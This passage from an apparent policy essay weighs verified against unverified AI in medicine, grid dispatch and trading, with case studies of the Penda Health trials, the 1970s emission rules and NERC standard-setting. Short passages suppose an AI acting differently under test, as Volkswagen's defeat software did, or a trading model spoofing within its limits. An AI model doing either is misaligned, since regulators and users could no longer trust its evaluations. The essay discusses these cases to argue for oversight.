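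Suppose that p is really 5%, so that the system does over three times as much harm as good on average. It still has a 77% chance of having no shared failure in its first five years. By then it would have prevented 1,500 errors, and its record would look excellent. But from five years without a shared failure, a regulator could conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below 45%. A regulator that counts only what it can measure will therefore tend to approve such systems, including some it should refuse.

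It may be easier to limit the size of a shared failure than to estimate its probability. If each update went to 5% of the hospitals first, and staff there noticed any serious fault before the others installed it, a failure would harm about 1,000 patients instead of 20,000. The break-even value of p would rise to 30%. But staggering updates works only for faults that appear quickly.

### Evidence from medicine

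Two large studies tested a general-purpose model in ordinary clinics run by Penda Health, a chain in and around Nairobi. Penda's AI Consult tool, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads clinicians' notes as they work and warns them of possible mistakes. Clinicians must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but they make the final decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

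A randomised trial of an almost identical tool was less encouraging. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI, but the true effect could be anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Clinicians with the tool did write better notes and treatment plans.

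The calculated gap of 300 errors amounts to three per 1,000 patients, which a trial of this size could easily miss. Rare harms are even harder to detect. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

Trials of doctors using AI on written cases have given mixed results. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 50 doctors diagnosed difficult cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, describes a trial of 92 doctors in which GPT-4 raised scores on decisions about patients' care by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians made diagnoses with an AI that compared its opinion with theirs.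 Their average accuracy was 82% or 85%, depending on whether the clinician or the AI gave an opinion first, compared with 75% using their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

These studies compare AI with ordinary care, not unverified AI with verified AI. The nearest thing to a verified alternative is the decision trees that Penda added to its medical records in 2019 and 2020, whose fixed rules engineers could check much more easily than a language model. According to Korom and colleagues, the clinics' adherence to treatment guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda was also making other improvements. But the rules covered only some common conditions and did little for the wide variety of other cases. This suggests that the main weakness of a simple, checkable system is its narrow coverage rather than its performance on the conditions it covers.

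Developers have released much stronger models since these trials, so the results probably understate what AI could now do for patients. If so, regulators face more pressure than the trials suggest, and that may include pressure to drop human review. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the 1,000 red warnings that experts examined. The experts judged the clinicians' decision whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. Someone will surely propose letting the AI act without human review. But the experts also judged 42 of the 1,000 warnings at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and without review nobody could reject that advice.

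### Power grids and trading

No published trial seems to compare verified and unverified AI in running a grid or in trading. For some narrow tasks, verification may reduce performance only slightly. The glucose-prediction networks described earlier were trained to follow a physiological rule with little loss of accuracy. On the grid, the loss is the line capacity that a limiter holds back.

Refusing unverified AI that performs better could cost enough to cause complaints. If an unverified dispatch system would save Britain an extra 1% of the £3 billion it spends each year on balancing the grid, refusing it would cost £30 million a year. If a blackout cost £3 billion, refusing the system would break even at an added blackout risk of one percentage point a year. The grid operator's accounts would show the savings every month, but the added risk would not be recorded anywhere.

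Some of an unverified AI's apparent advantage may come from hidden risk. An AI running a power grid can cut costs by holding less power in reserve or running lines closer to their limits, which looks like better performance until something fails. Similarly, a trading model can earn small, steady profits from a strategy that occasionally causes very large losses. So before accepting that an unverified system performs better, a regulator should compare it with the verified one at the same level of reserves or exposure.

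In trading, a bigger profit for one firm is often a loss for another. A fund may be right that it would earn more without a limiter, but this doesn't show that the public loses anything by having one.

### Which mistakes regulators fear

An older theory predicts that regulators will be too strict rather than too lenient. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress required drug makers to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law greatly reduced the number of new drugs and cost patients more than it saved them. Officials still have a reason to be strict. When they approve a harmful drug, the victims are known and Congress may hold hearings, whereas most of the people who would have been saved by a drug they delayed never find out.

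The political scientist Daniel Carpenter puts more weight on reputation. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart, 2018) cites his history of the FDA as showing how the agency built expertise over decades and kept its standing as an independent judge of safety and effectiveness. An agency that values its reputation will hesitate to approve something that may embarrass it. But delay can damage its reputation too when the people waiting are organised. Carpenter found that the FDA tended to approve drugs sooner when the disease had wealthy patient groups and more press coverage.

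The theory fits medical chatbots less well than it fits a drug that nobody can obtain before approval. MedTech Dive reported in September that consumer AI tools were proliferating. If the FDA refuses a medical chatbot, many patients will ask a general one, which nobody has reviewed for that purpose. Caution no longer looks like the safe choice for officials, because patients can see what they are missing and the FDA may get some of the blame if the unreviewed product harms them.

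This reasoning does not apply to an AI that controls an infusion pump or a power station, because the public has no easy way to use one without permission. Regulators can therefore refuse unverified AI for longest in these uses, where a proof is also most practical.

The FDA's recent behaviour roughly follows this pattern. It has relaxed oversight of some advisory software but refused to exempt some radiology AI. *AI as health care* (Scott, Prebula and Kontos) interprets the relaxation as a sign of support for innovation. Political pressure favours speed. *FDA Seeks Input on GenAI Medical Device Rules* (Chakraborty, 2026) notes that the agency's work on generative AI matches the Trump administration's aim of using AI to bring medical products to market faster. The bank regulators excluded generative AI, but this is weaker evidence of yielding because they cited its novelty, not its performance.

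The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued against delay in its 19 October letter to the FDA. It warned that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could keep useful tools from patients, discourage investment and cause the United States to lose its lead in medical AI. Rules that are too lax could also delay access if an accident made patients and hospitals distrust the technology. The Chamber also asked the FDA to count both kinds of bad advice: sending patients to hospital needlessly and failing to send them when they need care.

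The FDA could reply by asking companies for the equivalent of the 300 in the calculation. The Kenyan studies show how much the answer depends on what researchers measure. Korom and colleagues calculated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone, but the randomised trial found no clear reduction in failed treatments. Patients' organisations don't only ask for speed. The National Health Council wants labels to explain an AI device's limitations and when a person should oversee it.

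### The 1970 car-emission standards

Congress once required a technology that did not yet exist, and largely got it. At the end of 1970, it ordered carmakers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% by the 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by the 1976 models. The law set limits without saying how to meet them (Johnson, 2016, *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*). The market had given carmakers little reason to cut emissions. The president of the Society for Automotive Engineers wrote in 1970 that buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars (Johnson, *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*).

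The law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the 1975 limits on car emissions for one year. A company had to show, among other things, that it had tried in good faith to meet them and that effective technology was not available. Five companies applied in 1972, and the EPA refused them all. Of about 500 test cars, only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which cars had to comply. The EPA instead predicted emissions at 50,000 miles from readings at 4,000.

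International Harvester, which made light trucks, and the three largest American carmakers challenged the refusal. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit found the EPA's predictions too doubtful and sent the decision back to the agency. The court also compared the two possible mistakes, much as the break-even calculation does. The National Academy of Sciences had estimated that a year's delay would add little pollution, because the 1974 limits were already fairly strict. If the EPA refused the delay and the technology then failed, the damage to the economy could be grave, because about one American job in seven depended on making cars.

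An EPA official had argued that the agency could correct a mistaken refusal to suspend the emission limits by relaxing them later, but could not take back a mistaken suspension. The judges objected that relaxing the limits later would punish the company that had done most to comply. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and emission controls made cars perform worse. If the EPA relaxed the limits at the last minute, Ford would have prepared to build cleaner but less attractive cars, while its slower rivals sold better-performing ones. The judges also did not believe that the EPA would ever use its power to shut the industry down.

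In April 1973, the EPA granted the suspension but set stricter interim limits. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reproduces the agency's reasoning. The national limit for hydrocarbons fell from 3 grams per mile to 1.5, still above the full standard of 0.41. California, which bought about a tenth of new cars, had limits strict enough to require catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases. Manufacturers would therefore learn to mass-produce converters before needing them nationwide.

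According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), no new cars had catalytic converters in the 1974 model year, but over 80% did in 1975. The government had to make unleaded petrol available because lead stopped the converters from working properly.

In June 1975, President Ford preferred to keep the existing limits for another five years (White House, 1975). Congress eventually put off the full hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the other two until 1981, and also loosened the limit for nitrogen oxides (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, *Innovation and Technology Policy*, 2007).

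Airbags took much longer. In 1970, regulators ordered carmakers to install automatic crash protection within a few years, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly two decades. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that the difference came from politics and procedure, not cost or complexity. In particular, the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, while the EPA could grant only a one-year delay without Congress. Lee and colleagues think Gerard and Lave give too little weight to the technology itself and to how carmakers worked with their suppliers.

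### Do the same conditions hold for verified AI?

The National Research Council defines a technology-forcing standard as one that companies can meet with technology that has worked in experiments or pilot projects but is not yet widely available. Requiring verified limiters for pumps, power lines and trading systems would fit this definition. Requiring proof that a large language model gives safe medical advice would not, because nobody has produced such a proof even on a small scale, and the requirement would amount to banning the product. Hart gives California's 1990 zero-emission vehicle rule as an example of such overreach. Carmakers could not build compliant cars at a reasonable price, so they spent a decade lobbying and suing, and the state had to scale the rule back.

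Another advantage in the 1970s was that officials could measure exhaust with a standard test. A proof checker gives inspectors a similar test, provided they confirm the proof's assumptions and the software version. It may also be harder to cheat than an emissions test. Volkswagen later fitted diesel cars with software that recognised when they were being tested and cut pollution only during the test. An AI might also behave differently under test, but a proof that a limiter blocks every forbidden action holds outside tests too.

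Competition helped too. Hart credits a newcomer to the car-parts industry with introducing the catalytic converter, and describes electric utilities as monopolies with little reason to innovate. A utility might respond to a proof requirement by asking for an exemption, but an AI supplier that wanted to sell to every utility would have a strong reason to meet it. Regulators should therefore listen to suppliers as well as utilities when judging whether the requirement can be met.

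The EPA's hearings also informed carmakers, suppliers and consumer advocates as well as the agency, as Vinsel describes in *Establishing the State of the Art*. A regulator considering exemptions for AI could hold similar hearings and make companies show what they had tried to verify and where they had failed.

A firm limit on delay is the condition least likely to hold. The EPA could give carmakers only one extra year. A company using the proposed SANDBOX Act could get up to ten, and an agency can often change its own guidance at any time. If companies expect an extension, they will spend less on verification. Those that comply early may then suffer as Ford might have, paying for a cautious system while exempt competitors offer a better one. It would be fairer to delay by setting an interim standard for everyone. A regulator could require limiters on the most dangerous actions immediately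 and proofs of harder properties later.

The EPA official's argument about correcting mistakes may also be stronger for AI than it was for cars. A year of extra pollution did a small and fairly predictable amount of harm. A shared failure in medical AI could harm thousands of patients before anyone could withdraw the approval, whereas a regulator can lift a refusal as soon as better evidence arrives.

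### Ways to reduce the pressure

A limiter can make the choice much easier. In the hospital example, a simple verified program could hold a list of dangerous drug combinations and block any such prescription, whatever the model advised. Suppose this prevented the shared failure and still let the model prevent 240 of the 300 extra errors. Requiring the limiter would then lead to only 60 more errors a year, and the break-even value of p would fall from 1.5% to 0.3%, so the regulator could justify its rule even if a shared failure were quite unlikely. But the list would not help if the model began to misdiagnose a common illness in every hospital, so the benefit depends on knowing which failures to prevent.

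Easier proofs should also let engineers verify more elaborate limiters that block fewer harmless actions. But developers are also improving unverified models. For open-ended tasks such as diagnosis, where nobody can write an adequate specification, the performance gap between verified and unverified AI could widen even if proofs took no effort.

Accidents can shift opinion the other way. Thalidomide led to stricter drug laws, and after Knight Capital's losses few brokers could dismiss the risk from faulty trading software. But a regulator can't count on an accident to settle the argument in time. If p is 1.5%, the chance of a shared failure in the first ten years is only 14%, and ten years is long enough for hospitals to come to depend on the system. Smaller failures would give earlier warning. A regulator could require hospitals to report dangerous advice even when a doctor caught it, and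 check whether the same mistake was appearing in several hospitals at once.

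## Whether rules can change as fast as models

A regulator that requires verified AI must also keep its rule usable as the technology changes. Grid regulators spent ten years approving cybersecurity rules for a technology that was already established when they began. But in 2026, NERC wrote standards for data centres in about eight months.

### How long rules take

The slow case concerns virtualization, which lets one physical computer behave like several separate ones. The US government's standards institute published advice on securing it in January 2011. NERC's standards committee accepted a project that included it on 9 March 2016, according to NERC's *Unofficial Comment Form* (2016). In February 2020 FERC ordered NERC to send a schedule for finishing the project, and then an update every quarter. NERC's *Informational Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2024)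 is the last of 17 updates.

NERC needed at least five drafts of the standards. About 185 people from 116 companies commented on the fifth, according to NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2024). The standards passed their final ballot in April 2024, and NERC sent them to FERC in July. FERC proposed to approve them 14 months later, heard from seven organisations, and approved them in March 2026. Compliance becomes mandatory on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). That is more than 12 years after the project began, and drafting and voting took more than eight of those years. Virtualization caused only part of the delay, because the same project had to carry out other orders from FERC.

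While NERC worked on virtualization, companies became interested in the cloud. Some complained that the first draft would not help them move critical systems there, and the drafters replied in NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2021) that this was outside the project's scope. GE Vernova, which makes grid equipment, later asked FERC to address cloud services when it approved the standards, and FERC gave the same answer. The proposed 100-series is NERC's attempt to update its rules for the cloud.

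AI developers move much faster. In March 2016 OpenAI was three months old and had no language model. By the time FERC approved the virtualization standards, OpenAI had released five numbered generations, from GPT in 2018 to GPT-5 in August 2025. In the 20 months that FERC spent on NERC's petition, OpenAI released at least six leading models (o1, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2), roughly one every three months.

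Other regulators are quicker than NERC. The FDA aims to decide most 510(k) applications within 90 days and De Novo requests within 150, not counting days spent waiting for the company to answer questions. Timelines for financial rules vary more, as the table shows.

| Rule | Start | Approval | Binding | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid virtualization standards | Project accepted, March 2016 | March 2026 | July 2028 | Over 12 years |
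| Market Access Rule | Proposal, January 2010 | November 2010 | Mostly July 2011 | 18 months |
| FDA controls for insulin-dosing software | Application, July 2019 | About December 2019 | On approval | 5 months |
| Regulation AT | Proposal, November 2015 | Never | Never | Withdrawn in 2020 |
| Grid standards for data centres | Project authorised, March 2026 | Awaiting FERC | Not yet | 8 months to filing |

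The SEC and CFTC look somewhat faster in this table than they are, because their staff work on a rule for months or years before proposing it.

NERC has acknowledged that its standards lag behind practice. In January 2026 it released a roadmap for its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, the cybersecurity rules that the virtualization project revised. The American Public Power Association quotes Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, as saying that "the operating environment is evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development". This is good evidence of the lag, because NERC has little reason to exaggerate its own slowness.

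*Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) is weaker evidence about AI in particular. It lists AI and cloud services among the emerging risks that NERC considered, but the controls that Georgoulis picks out in it are familiar ones, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) for everyone who logs in remotely. Kim worried most that the stricter standards don't cover a growing share of grid equipment, including smaller systems and newly registered solar and wind plants. NERC plans to revise some standards and to issue guidance where companies need flexibility. Guidance is quicker to write, but companies may ignore it.

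### Why the data-centre standards were faster

In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in Virginia caused data centres to cut their demand by about 1,500 megawatts almost at once. Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026) report in *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* that the loss was spread over 25 substations, and that Texas has had more than 25 smaller incidents. A sudden fall in demand pushes voltage and frequency up, which can be as disruptive as losing a power plant.

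NERC set up a task force that October and issued an alert to the industry in September 2025, according to *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026). Its standards committee authorised the drafting project on 18 March 2026, and two days later NERC told FERC that it planned to file the first standards by the end of the year. In July, FERC made 31 December a binding deadline because it wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could give.

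NERC gave the public 30 days to comment on the drafts and held the first ballots during the last ten days of that period, according to its *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026). Patel reports that NERC filed its proposal in November, which was at least a month before the deadline. FERC has not yet approved the standards.

NERC had chosen the date before FERC imposed it, so the deadline alone does not explain this speed. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) describes a strategy of doing the easier parts first. The drafters chose the actions that would help most and could be ready in 2026, reused wording from existing standards where they could, and left out technical details that were still changing. They could also draw on almost two years of preparation, and repeated disturbances had made the danger hard to deny.

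The first standards will require data centres to supply data about how they behave in a disturbance, install recording equipment and obey grid operators' instructions. They do not yet include the most important requirement, which is to "ride through" a brief disturbance, meaning stay connected and keep drawing power. On 22 July, six days after FERC's order, another fault in Virginia cut data-centre demand by about 3,800 megawatts, even though the grid's protective equipment had cleared the fault as expected. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that this was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator. According to Meier, both FERC and NERC's board want a ride-through standard quickly, but work on standards will continue into 2027.

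The first standards will also cover fewer sites than NERC originally proposed. In April it suggested registering data centres that use at least 20 megawatts and connect at 60 kilovolts or more (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, 2026). By October the thresholds had risen to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026).

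NERC could probably treat AI in control rooms the same way. Within a year it might require companies to report which AI systems issue commands, keep a record of each version and save every command the AI gives. These duties resemble existing ones, and few companies would spend much to fight them. A requirement for proof is more like ride-through. It would do more for safety, but it would cost more and raise harder technical questions. FERC could keep NERC from stopping at reporting and record-keeping by setting a date for the proof requirement in the same order that calls for those rules.

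### Rewriting the rule and rechecking the model

People who say that regulation cannot keep pace with AI often combine two problems, that the text of a rule becomes outdated and that each new model needs new evidence even if the text stays the same.

The wording of NERC's old standards did not fit virtualization well. The standards relied on a secure perimeter around a company's equipment and a recorded configuration for each device, but engineers can move a virtual machine from one server to another. NERC had to revise 18 definitions and add four new ones.

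A rule about a hazard can last much longer. The draft grid requirement described earlier forbids an AI's commands from pushing power flows above their limits. Overloaded transmission lines will still overheat in 2036, whatever kind of AI issues the commands, so NERC would have little reason to rewrite that part. If developers began to build AI another way, NERC might have to rewrite the opening, which applies the rule to "software containing a trained model".

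The need for new evidence is harder to avoid. Suppose an agency takes five months to review each version of a medical AI. A company submits the newest model, starts using it in month five, and immediately submits the model that is newest then. It must keep using the first model until the second is approved in month ten. Its patients therefore always get advice from a model that was the newest five to ten months earlier. If the developer releases a new model every three months, three newer ones come out before the company can replace the first.

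Much of this delay comes from waiting for permission. Under the draft grid requirement, a utility would need a valid proof before using a new version of its AI, but it would not need NERC's prior approval. The speed of updates would then depend mostly on how fast the utility's engineers could produce proofs.

Repeating the proof for an updated network could be quite fast if the network is small. Suppose the proof consists of 10,000 separate problems, and each takes 116 seconds, the limit for the aircraft problems in the 2026 verification competition. One machine would need about 13 days, but 40 machines could finish in about eight hours. If the new network failed where the old one passed, the utility would have to retrain it or keep the old version. A company that uses a large language model has to rely on tests or a limiter instead of a proof.

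### The FDA's change control plans

A company with a predetermined change control plan can make updates that the FDA has authorised in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. Companies can use such plans with any of the three main routes to market.

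For example, a company might sell software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans from two makes of scanner. Its plan lists one change, retraining the model to work with a third make as well. The methods section requires a test on 1,000 scans the developers have not used before, including some from each make. The company may release the new version only if it finds at least 95% of the strokes on scans from each make and raises no more false alarms than the current version. In the assessment, the company explains that retraining might make the software worse on the first two makes, so the test reports results for each make separately.

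If the retrained software finds 96% of strokes on every scanner and raises no extra false alarms, the company can release it the same day. The company must keep the current version if the retrained one finds only 93% on one of the older scanners. To make the software look for brain tumours as well, the company would need a new submission, because the plan does not mention tumours and detecting them would be a new intended use.

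The plan's tests become less reliable the more often the company uses them. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 12 unsafe versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

This assumes that the results are independent. If the company reuses the same 1,000 scans, its developers may also gradually learn which changes raise the score. The FDA could require new scans each time and a higher pass mark for companies that update often. Proofs avoid this problem because trying many versions cannot make a false statement provable.

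### Could a plan cover a new general-purpose model?

Many AI products use a general-purpose model from another company. The maker of such a product would like its plan to cover replacing that model with the supplier's next one, but it cannot describe the change in much detail because the next model may not exist yet. The plan could instead allow "any later model from this supplier that passes the following tests". The safety of the replacement would then depend entirely on the tests.

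A good plan would make the company examine every new mistake a replacement model makes and reject the replacement if any of them could seriously harm a patient. An average score would not be enough, because it can improve even when the replacement makes new mistakes. Suppose the current model makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 test cases and its replacement makes 40. The replacement may have corrected 25 of the old mistakes and introduced 15 new ones, which doctors who have learned where the old model goes wrong will not expect.

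With tests like these, the FDA could reasonably allow replacement when the model has a narrow task. For example, the model might sort patients' messages into "urgent" and "routine", with a nurse reading both kinds the same day. The company can collect thousands of real messages for testing, and the nurse limits the harm from a mistake. Replacement would be even easier to justify in the infusion system described earlier, because the proof about its limiter covers whatever the model proposes. The company would still need to test whether the new model chose useful doses.

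A chatbot that gives open-ended medical advice should normally need a new submission when the developer replaces its model. The new model could answer any question differently, including questions that appear in no test. The developer may also have trained it to be more persuasive or more willing to give an opinion, and either change might affect how patients respond to a wrong answer. A company could avoid some of the regulatory work by submitting only every second or third model.

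### Ways to cope with slow rules

Regulators have several ways to make a rule last, each with a cost.

Regulators can write the rule in terms of outcomes. The CFTC did this when it replaced Regulation AT with three broad principles, which took only about six months from proposal to adoption. The drawback is vagueness. A firm that must "prevent" or "limit" disruptions does not know how much evidence is enough, and the agency may have trouble proving a violation. A numerical limit avoids much of this vagueness, but only where regulators can measure the harm. A rule labeled outcome-based can also become outdated. FERC describes the CIP standards as "results-based", yet NERC still had to rewrite 11 of them to accommodate virtualization. An outcome-based rule lasts only if its definitions also avoid assumptions about the technology.

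A regulator can also refer to a technical standard written by an outside body, such as the International Organization for Standardization. Experts there could specify which proof checkers are reliable and revise the list as the tools improve. But when an American federal agency incorporates a standard into a regulation, it adopts one particular edition and has to amend the regulation to adopt a newer one. The FDA can act faster on medical devices because it publishes a list of standards it recognises and can update the list without writing a regulation. However, companies usually don't have to follow those standards. Relying on outside standards also gives influence to whoever writes them, which may be the companies that have to meet them.

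Freezing the model is the simplest way to avoid rechecking new versions. A company proves or tests one version and uses it for years. A utility that runs a small neural network on its own computers can easily do this. It is harder with a developer's remote service, because developers often withdraw old models. A frozen model also misses improvements in performance. Suppose a new model each year would have prevented another 100 serious errors a year in a group of hospitals. Missing three upgrades would lead to 100 extra errors in the first year, 200 in the second and 300 in the third, or 600 in all. The hospitals would also miss any improvement in the model's resistance to attackers.

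An AI's surroundings can change even when the AI is frozen. The events in Virginia would have discredited a 2023 proof that assumed data centres keep running through a fault, even though nobody had changed the software. The new draft data-centre standards address a similar problem. Meier explains that they would require data-centre owners to update the information that grid planners use in their models at least every 13 months, and sooner after certain changes. A rule on verified AI should likewise require companies to recheck their assumptions on a schedule, even if they never update the AI.

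The most useful remedy for machinery is to certify the limiter and let the company change the AI behind it, as trading firms already can under the Market Access Rule. Neither the rule's text nor the proof then has to change. The drawback is that the company must keep the full safety margin, such as the 16 megawatts held back in the power-line example, even if the AI improves. Engineers could reduce the margin only by improving their description of the grid or installing a faster fallback, and either would require a new proof.

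Even with a certified limiter, regulators also have reason to examine a new model, because it may be more likely than the old one to cause harms outside the specification. For example, a trading model might behave well for years, and its replacement might start spoofing while staying within its exposure limit. A regulator could let a company replace its model without a new proof, but require it to run the new model alongside the old one for a few weeks, without letting the new one act, and investigate where their decisions differ.

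## General-purpose models that fall between regulators

A rule about limiters can outlast many generations of AI, but it applies only where a regulator has authority. The FDA's authority depends on the purpose for which a maker offers its product, while the SEC and NERC supervise particular companies. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its developer usually holds no licence in medicine, finance or electricity. The same model might help a patient choose an insulin dose, trade shares for an investor and advise a grid operator, without its developer having to answer to any of these regulators.

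### Medical advice from a product that is not a medical device

A company that sells an app for adjusting insulin doses needs the FDA's authorisation. A general chatbot whose terms warn against medical use may recommend the same dose without any review, although a wrong dose from either is equally dangerous.

The review *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* explains that developers can keep a language model outside device regulation if they did not design it for medical purposes. Another review, *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that general-purpose models carry warnings against clinical use, but the public increasingly relies on them for health decisions.

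In 2024 the FDA had not authorised any language model to support clinicians' decisions. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested whether two popular models would give the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates as a medical device. Although they were instructed to comply with the FDA's guidance, the models readily gave such support across a range of scenarios.

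This is good evidence that instructions, which nothing separate from the model enforces, are a poor substitute for a limiter. It is weaker evidence about how often doctors or patients receive such advice, since the researchers were trying to induce it. Newer models may also follow instructions better. The FDA relaxed its policy in January 2026, so it might now choose not to regulate some of these answers.

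The FDA has no easy way to close this gap. If it treated every program that can give medical advice as a device, it would have to review nearly every chatbot, including those used mainly for recipes and homework. If it relied entirely on the developer's stated purpose, a developer could avoid review by adding a disclaimer. The FDA can also look at advertising, which would catch a company that disclaims medical use in its terms but promotes it on television. But this would miss a developer that never mentions medicine, even if millions of its users ask about their symptoms.

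European law has a similar difficulty even when a company declares a medical purpose. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* examines companies that adapt a general-purpose model to one medical task. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a company to identify, estimate and reduce the risks of its device, which is hard to do for a model with such wide abilities. A model adapted to summarise hospital letters might also answer a doctor who asks which antibiotic to prescribe, although the company has assessed only the risks of bad summaries. The company could add a filter to block such questions, but it would have to show that the filter works however the doctor words them. The sentence filters in the 2026 verification competition often failed that kind of test.

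### AI agents in retail brokerage accounts

Some American brokers now let ordinary customers connect another company's AI agent to their accounts and have it choose and place trades by itself. In a letter of 23 June 2026, Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins who is responsible when such an agent makes a mistake (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026).

The members pointed out that brokers disclaim control or supervision of the agents in their disclosures and warn that the agents may misinterpret instructions or act on outdated information. They also wrote that AI firms had operated "largely outside" securities regulation even though their systems were making or enabling investment decisions. According to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026), customers could already use agents to trade shares,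 cryptocurrencies and options.

The letter contained 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July. The members asked when an agent or its developer would have to register with the SEC, and whether a customer's use of an agent reduces the broker's duties. They also asked whether the SEC had granted these services any exemption or no-action relief, whether it had required limits on funding, positions or order size, and whether it needed new powers from Congress. They urged the SEC to reconsider the problems behind its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software.

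These accounts are partly regulated, because an agent's orders still have to pass the broker's checks under the Market Access Rule. But those checks mainly protect the broker and the market. Suppose an investor gives an agent control of $20,000, and its trades lose 2% of the balance each day. Even if every order is small, correctly priced and within the broker's limits, about $10,900 is left after 30 trading days.

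Other rules protect investors from bad advice, but it is unclear who has to follow them when a customer uses a general assistant for trading. A broker has to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade, but it can argue that it recommended nothing. People paid to advise on securities usually have to register as investment advisers. A developer that charges $20 a month for the assistant can argue that it sells software and that the customer chose to use it for trading.

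The SEC could close part of this gap without regulating the developer by requiring brokers to place a limiter on each account that an agent controls. If an investor set aside $2,000 for the agent, and the limiter allowed only purchases of shares paid for in full with that money, the investor could not lose more than $2,000 through the agent's trades. The broker could prove this without access to the AI. However, the broker could not use the limiter to prove that the trades suited a retired person who needed the money next month.

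### Suppliers that NERC cannot reach

NERC can penalise only the companies on its register. When FERC ordered a standard on supply-chain risks in 2016, it told NERC not to impose obligations directly on suppliers. The resulting standard, CIP-013, also does not require utilities to renegotiate existing contracts.

A utility's contract with its software supplier may not bind the developer of the underlying model. Suppose a utility buys dispatch software that a small engineering firm built on a large developer's model. After a line overloads, an auditor wants to know which version of the model was running. The utility asks the engineering firm, which asks the developer, which may have deleted the record. Every contract in the chain would have to require the record to be kept, but the engineering firm probably had to accept the developer's standard terms. NERC could penalise the utility for lacking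 the record. That would give the utility a reason to demand better terms but wouldn't increase its bargaining power.

An AI developer that owns a large enough data centre may soon be registered with NERC, but only as a consumer of electricity. This registration would give it no duties concerning a model that helps a utility run the grid.

NERC might have more authority when a developer runs the service itself. Section 215 covers operators of the bulk power system, and a company whose remote model sends commands directly to power plants looks rather like an operator. This argument would be much weaker for a model that only sends proposals to a limiter or a person at the utility. NERC would therefore have the most authority over models that control power plants directly, which is also the arrangement it should most want to prevent.

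### One model behind several industries

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines. The fault did not involve AI, but a widely used model could fail in a similar way. People would quickly notice if the model stopped working, but they might take much longer to notice that an update had made it misread some tables of numbers, or that an attacker had secretly changed its behaviour.

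Suppose hospitals, brokers and utilities each rely on an AI with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If they use three unrelated models that fail independently, the chance that all three industries suffer a failure in the same year is

0.01³ = 0.000001,

or one in a million. If they share one model and its failures affect everyone, the chance is 1%. But each regulator would observe the same 1% risk in its own industry either way, so none could discover the difference from its own records.

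Simultaneous failures may also do more harm than separate ones. A hospital can usually manage for a few hours without its AI or without mains electricity. Losing both would leave staff sorting patients by hand while the building ran on generators. Limiters would block many of the model's worst actions in each industry, but they could also hand control to human staff in every industry at once.

Small signs of trouble are easy to miss when they are split among agencies. Suppose each regulator investigates a model after receiving five similar reports in a month, and a faulty update leads to three reports to the FDA, four to the SEC and two to NERC that month. No regulator investigates, although the nine reports together are well above the threshold.

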